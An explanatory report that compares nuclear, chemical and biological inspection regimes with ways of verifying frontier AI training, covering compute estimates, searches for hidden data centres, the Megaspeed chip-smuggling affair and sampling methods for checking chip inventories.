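The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The country declares all its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors measure it, check the records, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the aim is to detect the diversion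 of a "significant quantity" in time.

A significant quantity is roughly what a country would need for one bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A country with 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% has 240 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly ten significant quantities.

This system could detect a loss from a declared store but was poor at finding undeclared ones. Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. They saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site (IAEA Bulletin, 1992). The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no hard information.

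After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the ceasefire terms gave inspectors much greater powers. They discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, and in September a team found many documents about its weapons programme. Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, later wrote that the news "shook the world", according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry.

In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples of declared material from a North Korean plant and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The following year the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. Safeguards agreements already allowed "special inspections" of this kind, so the agency's difficulty was partly political.

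In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their safeguards agreements. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, countries that do so must report not only their nuclear material but also research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no such material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. A factory making centrifuge parts can therefore attract attention before it has handled any uranium. Countries must also supply their general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

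Inspectors can also visit places the country has not declared, with at least 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). They can take environmental samples there, for example by wiping surfaces to collect tiny uranium particles. They may ask for access to check that there is no undeclared material or to resolve a question about a declaration, so an odd export record or an inconsistency between two reports can prompt a request.

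Several countries with significant nuclear activities have not accepted the protocol. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), which lists countries as of 31 December 2024, does not include Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria or Venezuela. Also missing are Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which says it has left it. Others, including Algeria, Belarus and Malaysia, had signed the protocol but not brought it into force. Iran signed in 2003 and applied it provisionally from January 2016, but stopped in February 2021.

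Accepting the protocol is also not enough for the IAEA to conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's board in June, counts 75 countries for which the agency has reached that conclusion. The agency was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol in force.

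Saudi Arabia may get American nuclear technology without accepting the protocol. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a draft safeguards text that allows inspections at two hours' notice when inspectors are already on a declared site, but no snap inspections elsewhere. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi called the outcome "very satisfactory". The draft would let inspectors go anywhere on a covered site, which addresses one lesson from Tuwaitha, but it would not help them with a secret plant in another part of the country.

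If a country breaks its agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Neither body can make a determined government let inspectors in. North Korea expelled them in 2009, and the agency now watches mainly by satellite as the country expands its enrichment plants. In Iran, the agency could not verify a stock of highly enriched uranium that it had previously estimated at more than 400 kilograms. The European Union blamed Iran's lack of cooperation.

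The United States, which already has nuclear weapons, accepted its own version of the protocol in 2009. Under the U.S. Code, inspections at American sites generally cannot extend to pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the protocol requires it. Companies can tolerate inspectors who mostly want to know about nuclear material, but an inspector at an AI company would need the research data.

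### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers thousands of ordinary factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and civilian use. It also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals. Companies report to their own government, which passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors visit selected plants, about 240 in a normal year.

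| Category | Example | Main limit or declaration threshold | Notice of a routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | No country may hold more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection | Usually 24 to 72 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours |
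| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a poison gas | 30 tonnes a year | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention compare a plant with its declaration and check that it isn't making any Schedule 1 chemicals. A company can cover unrelated equipment and keep recipes out of sight, an arrangement called managed access. Inspectors can also set their instruments to identify only chemicals on the treaty's lists. American chemical manufacturers helped work out these procedures in trial inspections and then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. They had a commercial interest in its approval because the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it.

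The treaty bans making any toxic chemical as a weapon, even one that is not on its lists or has not been invented yet. But routine inspections follow the lists, which can fall behind new developments in chemistry. The members added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, the year after attackers had used one in the English city of Salisbury. A small group working in a hidden laboratory, as Aum Shinrikyo did in its early experiments, might also stay below the thresholds and never have to declare anything.

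Challenge inspections are meant for suspicions of that kind. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives and has no right to refuse. It can, however, negotiate what the inspectors see and delay their entry to the site for up to 108 hours. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it.

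No country used this right to demand an inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a challenge in return. American law even lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, regardless of the treaty. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some violations, but it probably weakens over time if governments are afraid to carry it out.

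Governments are also responsible for punishing violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty requires each member to make chemical weapons a crime for people and companies on its territory, so police and courts can deal with a private offender. If a state breaks the treaty, the members can suspend some of its rights or take the case to the UN. They suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, after investigators had concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons.

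### Why biology has no inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty the Soviet Union broke with Biopreparat, are supposed to exchange annual reports on their high-security laboratories and defence research. Many do not, and nobody checks the reports. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

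From 1995 to 2001, diplomats in Geneva negotiated a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the draft, countries would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made routine visits to declared sites and investigated accusations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator said the protocol would put national security and business secrets at risk without making violations much easier to detect. The talks collapsed, and that December the US tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

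American drug companies feared losing trade secrets. They had more to lose than chemical manufacturers because someone who takes a few cells of a valuable strain can grow as much of it as they like, which isn't possible with a drop of a chemical product. Still, managed access could have kept visitors away from the strains, and drug companies already let health regulators into their plants. Trade secrets explain why the companies wanted strict limits on visits, but not why the US government gave up on the whole protocol.

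Biodefence better explains the American decision. In September 2001, journalists revealed that the US had been running secret projects to study biological threats. In one, a Defense Department team built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether anyone would notice. The government considered the work defensive and therefore legal, but other countries might have disagreed. Inspectors could have revealed the projects and the weaknesses in American defences that had prompted them.

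The technical objection is also serious. Many dangerous microbes occur in nature, a small sample can multiply within days, and staff can sterilise a tank before inspectors arrive, as they apparently did at some Soviet sites. There is also no threshold quantity for anthrax bacteria comparable to the IAEA's 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Biological inspection can work, though. UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could have used. In 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. The inspectors had tracked supplies rather than microbes, but they also had powers that few governments would accept in peacetime.

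The technical problems reduced the protocol's value, and biodefence increased its drawbacks for the United States in particular. Together, these explain the American rejection better than trade secrets alone. Export controls were another obstacle, because Iran and several other countries wanted the protocol to loosen controls on biological equipment and Western governments resisted.

### Rules that stopped at the company door

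In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create a dangerous microbe. In February 1975, a meeting of scientists at Asilomar, California, recommended precautions, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the funder of most American medical research, turned into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory security.

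Researchers submitted their planned experiments to their university's biosafety committee, which checked the laboratory and reported to the NIH. The NIH had no team of inspectors, so it usually learned of violations from the researchers' colleagues or the press. Its main penalty was to withhold funding. Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, lost some of his federal grants after he used recombinant DNA on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 without the required approval.

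A company that took no federal money had no funding to lose by ignoring the NIH's safety standards. The drug industry's trade association said that its members would follow the standards voluntarily, but companies objected to disclosing their plans and to a ten-litre limit on most cultures, which ruled out manufacturing. In 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could submit projects confidentially. Eli Lilly, which was preparing to sell human insulin made by bacteria, sought approval to use larger tanks. Companies probably took part because NIH approval reassured neighbours and investors and made new legislation less likely.

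Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have bound private companies. None passed. Scientists lobbied against them, and new experiments suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria were unlikely to survive in people.

Some local governments regulated recombinant DNA research without waiting for Congress. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to halt their riskier experiments for three months. A board of residents, most of them without scientific training, spent the next few months questioning researchers on both sides. It recommended allowing the work with extra precautions, and in February 1977 the city made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone within its limits, including companies. The rules evidently did not drive the industry away, since Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened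 in Cambridge a few years later.

California and New York have moved ahead of Congress on AI in much the same way. But the NIH could relax its guidelines from 1978 onwards because the feared microbes did not appear, whereas each recent generation of AI models has done better on tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

These arrangements worked best where the dangerous material was scarce, came from few suppliers and was easy to count, and where its owners accepted inspection. AI meets some of these conditions, but mostly during model training.

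| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Some key ingredients | Few; many microbes occur in nature | Advanced chips, but not copies of a model |
| Few suppliers | Yes, for enrichment and reprocessing | No, thousands of plants | No | Yes, for advanced chips |
| Countable items | Kilograms of material | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Equipment and supplies, but hardly the microbes | Chips and FLOP, but not capabilities |
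| Accepted inspection | Yes, in most countries | Yes, by treaty | Only by a country's own regulators | Mostly voluntary in the US; EU powers since August 2026 |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that governments monitor compute as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium, under a system that could halt the largest training runs worldwide. The paper argues that compute is a good trigger for oversight because developers need it for frontier models and regulators can measure it before a dangerous ability appears.

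Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed compute limit would go out of date. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 is as dangerous now as it was in 1970, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model with an eighth of the compute, and a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would not cover the new model. They suggest that experts revise the limit regularly, lowering it when tests show that developers can do more with less compute. That is sensible, but the experts would need to know about the most efficient models, which companies may be using only internally.

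Counting is even less useful once a model's weights exist, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. When someone steals uranium, the owner has less of it, which is how the Commission noticed the problem in Apollo. A thief can also copy a bacterial strain, but copying weights is faster, and using them requires computers instead of a laboratory.

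Inspecting an AI developer would also intrude more on its business than inspecting a chemical plant does. An OPCW inspector can test for sarin without learning how the company makes its other products. An examiner who wants to know whether an AI model can plan a cyberattack has to use the model, often with its safeguards off, and may need to see how the company trained it. Developers have allowed some of this access, but usually for models they chose to submit, so examiners may see only part of what a developer has, as the inspectors did when they toured a quarter of Tuwaitha.

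## Could a developer hide a large AI project today?

A private developer would find it hard to hide a data center with enough chips to train a frontier model. The chips for one large training run cost roughly $2 billion and use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, so suppliers, lenders and power companies would all see signs of it. It would be much easier to hide what the chips were computing at a known site, because these companies would not necessarily find out.

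### How large is a frontier training run?

Consider a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is five times the level at which SB 53 begins to treat a model as a frontier model. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that came out in 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs:

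5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 145,000 chips

If 100,000 H100s use 130 megawatts (MW), including their cooling and networks, then 145,000 use about 190 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s use about 6 MW, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes. At that rate, the whole run would use about 174 MW.

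Developers now train their leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Figures in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling from the research organisation Epoch AI, imply that one B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. A B200 is rated at about 1,000 watts and an H100 at 700. The second column below assumes that the rest of the site's power use rises in the same proportion.

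| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Share of that speed achieved | 40% | 40% |
| Chips needed for 100 days | 145,000 | 58,000 |
| Power per chip, with cooling and networks | 1.3 kW | 1.9 kW |
| Total power | 190 MW | 110 MW |

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. A developer that could wait 200 days would need half as many chips, and one that achieved only 30% of the rated speed would need a third more. The calculation also leaves out the experiments that come before a final training run.

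The chips for the example run would cost about $2 billion at the prices in Epoch AI's smuggling cases, roughly $35,000 for each B200. That is a lot of money to spend without anyone noticing, but the run needs less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply a global stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would have the same total speed) at the end of 2025.

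### Looking for the building

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies advanced AI risks, rated dozens of ways to check whether a country is complying with an AI agreement. They assumed the cheater was a government willing to spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. A private company has less money and cannot stop its staff from leaving, so a method too weak to work against a state may still work against a company.

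Satellite photographs show new buildings, substations and cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart consider this method highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to set up. But a photograph is unlikely to show whether a data centre trains AI models or stores bank records, and some data centres look much like other industrial buildings. Cooling equipment may be the best clue, because some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, although many H100s use air.

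Infrared images show whether a site is running. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a 110 MW data centre gives off about 110 MW of heat. Satellites have carried thermal cameras for decades. However, these images cannot distinguish AI from other computing, because a chip that trains a model gives off the same kind of heat as one that selects advertisements. Factories and power stations also give off heat, so a warm site is not necessarily a data centre.

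Electricity records are more useful for detecting large sites than small ones. A grid operator will know about a new customer that wants 110 MW, and its meters record how much power the customer uses. Officials would still need access to the readings and a way to interpret them. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW, and a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would be hard to pick out among so many data centres.

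Scher and Thiergart conclude that searching for secret data centres could support a system of checks but should not be its main part. They think such a search may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. The example run, with 58,000 B200s at one site, is only slightly above that threshold.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, whereas there are tens of thousands of data centres, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

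Suppliers' records show who bought the chips and how many. A government could build on them by requiring every data centre operator to register its AI chips and report any sale or move. Scher and Thiergart rate such a registry as highly feasible within a year. The main difficulty is registering the millions of chips already in use, which nobody was tracking centrally when they wrote in 2024. Purchase records also reveal little about what the chips are for, since an order for 58,000 chips looks the same whether the buyer plans a secret training run or wants to rent them to a thousand ordinary customers.

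A chain of custody would extend these records beyond the first sale. Every company that stored or transferred a chip would document it, so inspectors could compare the serial numbers in a data centre with those on the list. Scher and Thiergart consider the low-tech version, which uses registries, inspections and cameras, technically possible now but politically difficult. A single undocumented transfer can break the chain, and the lost chip is then hard to find because from a distance it looks like any other computer equipment.

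Chips could also help show where they are. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the location down to a region, though not to a building. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take two to four years to develop, mainly because each chip needs a secret digital key to prove its identity and they doubted that existing chips protected their keys well enough. Nvidia has since introduced Fleet Intelligence, a system to help detect smuggling. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the US Senate about the system but gave no results, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

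### Intelligence and informants

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, study power grids and break into computer networks. None of this requires new technology, but agencies have many other targets and need a reason to look at a particular company.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking the hundreds or thousands of specialists who could contribute to frontier AI or to making its chips. If many of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, they might have joined a secret project, but they might equally have joined an ordinary company that, like most frontier developers now, does not publish its research. Scher and Thiergart think this method could be ready within a year, but a democracy would have to accept its government monitoring the careers of people who had done nothing wrong.

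An informant inside the project can explain its purpose, as Vladimir Pasechnik did for Biopreparat, which photographs and purchase records can't show. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers to be more likely in companies than in secret state projects. But an informant has to understand the work well enough to be worried by it, and then find an official who will listen.

### Do several weak methods make a strong one?

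Suppose that five methods each have a 30% chance of finding a hidden project. Each then has a 70% chance of missing it. If the methods are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 83%. For methods with chances p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, the formula is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

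Nobody has measured these chances for real AI projects, and the 30% is only an illustration. Assuming independence also overstates the chance of detection, because the same circumstances can defeat several methods at once. For example, a project that moves into an existing data centre needs little construction and may not change the site's heat or power use much. If it doesn't show up in satellite photographs, it probably won't show up in infrared images or electricity records either.

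The effect can be large. If half of all hidden projects are careless and half are careful, and each method has a 50% chance of finding a careless one but only a 10% chance of finding a careful one, the average for each method is still 30%. Five methods would find 97% of the careless projects but only 41% of the careful ones, or 69% overall. If all five methods always succeeded or failed together, they would find only 30%, the same as one method.

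Investigators can recover some of this loss by using one clue to direct the next search. They can use an odd purchase to decide which site to photograph, and the photograph to decide whose electricity records to request. This only works if the clues reach the same office, which took far too long in the Aum Shinrikyo case.

More methods also produce more false alarms. If each of five independent methods wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary sites, together they would flag about 23%, or more than 110 out of 500 ordinary large data centres. Without the staff and legal authority to visit those sites, officials would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

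### The Megaspeed affair

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, shows how hard it can be to find chips after a lawful sale. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report from November 2026, says Alice Huang founded the company in 2023 and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that Megaspeed sent some of Nvidia's best chips to China, which American law forbids without a licence.

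The official actions are the best-documented part of the affair. The US government says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after Commerce Department monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police jointly inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but when the government described the case in November 2026, it announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang.

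On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, along with several related companies and a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They now need a licence to receive American exports. Megaspeed says it complies with US export law, and Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

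The main allegation rests on reporting, quoted by Epoch AI, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025 but that Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. A developer with all of them in working order could complete the example training run in about 130 days.

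Chips missing from an inventory may have been smuggled, but they could also be in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not count. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Those chips were still in Malaysia, though it is unclear why nobody was using them. Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, but his trade ministry is still investigating. On 12 November 2026, about two years after the American investigation began, Megaspeed announced that it had hired a law firm to count its chips.

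Bloomberg found firmer evidence that restricted chips had reached China. A company in Shanghai had borrowed money against a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips about the size of a very large fridge, and the bank's filings gave the serial number. Reporters entered the number into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. Gigabyte would not tell them who had bought it. The borrower says it provides services to Megaspeed, and Alice Huang has ties to investors in the data centre where the rack stands. The Straits Times notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware there.

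Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Senators reminded him that in November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, he had said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" to China. He could not recall when he had learned of the decision to stop those sales, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

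Any system that relies on suppliers' records creates a conflict of interest, because it requires companies to report on their best customers. Representative Brian Mast, who questioned Nvidia's general counsel in private, said afterwards that the company had the controls of a video game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). This is a politician's summary of testimony that the public has not heard.

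The case is evidence that present arrangements cannot reliably track chips. Officials knew the company, its supplier and several of its sites, yet they took about two years to go from suspicion to blacklisting. Some of that delay may have been political. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly about the Commerce Department's slowness, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the delay. The case is weaker evidence that a proper chain of custody would fail, since nobody had set one up. Under the system Scher and Thiergart propose, Gigabyte would have had to record the buyer of the Shanghai rack and give that record to a regulator.

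### How many chips have gone missing?

Megaspeed is one of many cases. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, enough for more than four of the example training runs at once. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations cover fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents, and courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

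To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It assumed about 25%, with a wide range around that figure, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and the size of their orders. The two methods gave roughly 530,000 and 700,000, which makes the total more believable, although both used some of the same news reports.

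Nvidia rejects the idea that smuggling matters. A spokesperson said that the diversion in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). That figure excludes any diversion that never reached a court. Even a small percentage can still matter, because less than 1% of the world's chips could train a frontier model.

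Nvidia was responding to the security firm Lava's discovery of 4,724 Nvidia chips through monitoring software that the chips' operators had left open to the internet. The chips' internet addresses appeared to be in China, and 32 of the chips were B300s, a restricted model. Lava warned that the hardware could be elsewhere, since traffic can pass through China, and that its finding did not establish a violation. Like the Shanghai bank filing, the discovery came from a record created for another purpose.

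Hiding a large AI project would be much harder than what most buyers of smuggled chips have done. Epoch AI describes a market with dozens of dealers, some of whom sell a few hundred chips at a time. Chinese law does not forbid the trade, so the buyers have reason to hide from Washington but not from their own government. A private developer would have to bring 58,000 B200s together and keep them secret from every government.

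### Why detection is getting harder

A developer can train a model across several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres with fast connections between them, and researchers have found ways to train smaller models with much less communication between sites. Scher and Thiergart describe how 20 data centres, each with 5,000 H100s and needing only about 6 MW, could do the work of one with 100,000 H100s. They suppose, for illustration, that this might add 30% to the cost, which a determined government would gladly pay.

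Splitting a project's hardware across many sites hinders satellite searches more than it hinders informants, because each building is less conspicuous. Twenty sites require more leases, deliveries and staff than one, so more people could notice something odd, and the whole project may be harder to keep secret. Inspectors have another reason to track the chips, which would still have to come from the same few manufacturers.

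The hardware and power needed to train a given model also fall over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 58,000 B200s to train today would take about 6,400 in two years, and the power needed would fall from 110 MW to 12 MW. Hundreds of existing data centres could supply that much. The work chips do per watt was also growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a developer with newer chips might need only 5 MW.

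These rates come from data up to 2024 and may have changed. If AI is speeding up research as much as METR estimates, training methods could now be improving faster. But the biggest developers benefit from the same progress, so a small hidden project in 2028 would probably match today's best models rather than the best models of that year. Whether that is dangerous depends on how well defenders use the two years in between. They could repair many of the software flaws that a model like Astra can find, but a known biological weapon would be as deadly as before.

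Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory. It could fit on a single server with eight B200s, which has about 1.4 terabytes. Harmful use can also be cheap, as AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. Searches for large data centres would not find someone running a few copies of a stolen model. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend guarding the weights so closely that they never leave a small number of data centres.

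### Hiding the purpose instead of the building

An established developer could hide a large project in its existing data centres, which already contain the chips and which everyone expects to be busy. Epoch AI compares its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to xAI's total at the end of 2025. A company of that size could complete the example training run by using 22% of its chips for 100 days. That is about 6% of its computing capacity for the year, which it could easily record as routine research.

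If a developer hid a large AI project in a declared data centre, satellite photographs and power bills would look normal. Even a perfect chain of custody for the chips would not reveal the project, because every chip would be where the records placed it. Civilian production at the Soviet Union's dual-use plants concealed weapons work in a similar way. To find the project, an inspector would have to learn what the chips were doing, which would require access to the company's computing records or the chips themselves.

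When developers rent chips, a regulator could know where every chip is without knowing whose model it is training. A cloud provider knows how much computing power a customer uses and when, but may not know what the customer is training. US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, with some restrictions. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott's complaint at the December hearing that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in this way.

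In the United States, a developer might be able to hide a large AI project without falsifying anything. California and New York do not require developers to announce training runs, so a developer can start one in its own data centre and not mention it. Its engineers would know, but they might see no reason to report a project that broke no rule.

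## How can outsiders check a laboratory that has declared its work?

Outsiders could check a developer's count of its chips with a few hundred random inspections, but nobody has built a complete system for checking what the chips compute. For now, outsiders rely mainly on evaluators who work inside the company and employees who are willing to talk to find that out. Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting such evaluators in the autumn of 2026, on terms the companies largely set themselves.

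### How many chips must an inspector see?

Suppose that a developer declares 100,000 chips and an inspector wants to know whether they are all in place. She can draw serial numbers at random from the developer's list and ask to see those chips. The IAEA (1982) published a formula for the size of such a sample in its manual for nuclear inspectors:

n = N(1 − b<sup>1/d</sup>)

Here N is the number of declared items, d is the number missing, n is the number the inspector checks, and b is the chance she will accept of overlooking the loss. Any one missing item has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of her sample, so the chance that all d stay out is about (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

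For a 95% chance of detection, b is 0.05. The inspector then needs about 300 checks if 1,000 chips are missing, about 2,950 if 100 are missing, and nearly 26,000 if only ten are. The formula is a good approximation. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation saves the IAEA at most three checks in any case that matters for nuclear inspection.

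Large losses are therefore easy to detect. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, seven random checks would have had a better than 95% chance of revealing it. But no outsider had a complete list of where each chip should be, so none could make those checks.

A developer gains nothing by taking chips from several sites instead of one. If it has ten sites of 10,000 chips each, the inspector checks about 30 chips at each site. A developer that takes 100 chips from every site has a 74% chance of escaping notice at any one of them, but only about a 5% chance of escaping notice at all ten.

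Deciding how many missing chips should count as a serious loss is harder. Nuclear inspectors start from an amount of material. In one of the IAEA's examples, a fuel plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kilograms of uranium in each, and the inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,500 kilograms, or 75 items, which takes 470 checks. There is no agreed equivalent amount for chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training, points out that inspectors will need larger samples as chips become faster and training methods more efficient.

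### Why a correct count is not enough

A developer could pass this inspection with every chip in its rack while half of them trained a model that it had never mentioned.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, divides the remaining problem into parts. An inspector has to establish that the chips really did the declared work, that this work followed the rules, and that the same chips did no other large job. The inspector must also rule out undeclared sites, which needs the search methods that Scher and Thiergart assessed. A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is weakest, so a system with one bad check is inadequate even if the other three work well.

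Baker and colleagues had treaties between rival states in mind, but a regulator could use the same methods on a company. The methods cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. This spares universities and small firms from inspection but leaves some dangerous uses of a finished model unchecked.

### Following one training job

The example below uses the training run from the previous section, in which 58,000 B200 chips performed 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over 100 days. The steps come from the proposals, and the numbers are illustrative. No developer has put a frontier model through the whole process.

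The developer first declares the training run and hands over the training code, the data, the final weights and copies of the weights saved during training. These are among the company's most valuable assets, so they go to secure machines that both sides trust, where software can test them without giving an inspector a copy.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips save snapshots of a model's weights at random times while a job runs. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip saves only the share of the weights it holds. The times are random because a developer that knew them in advance could load false weights just before each snapshot. Saving a snapshot may force thousands of other chips to wait, so inspectors should ask for as few as they need.

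Outsiders can also monitor the network with a tap that copies a random sample of the traffic between chips. Chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, so if the developer declared a single job but the tap shows two groups of chips that never exchange anything, the site is probably running two jobs.

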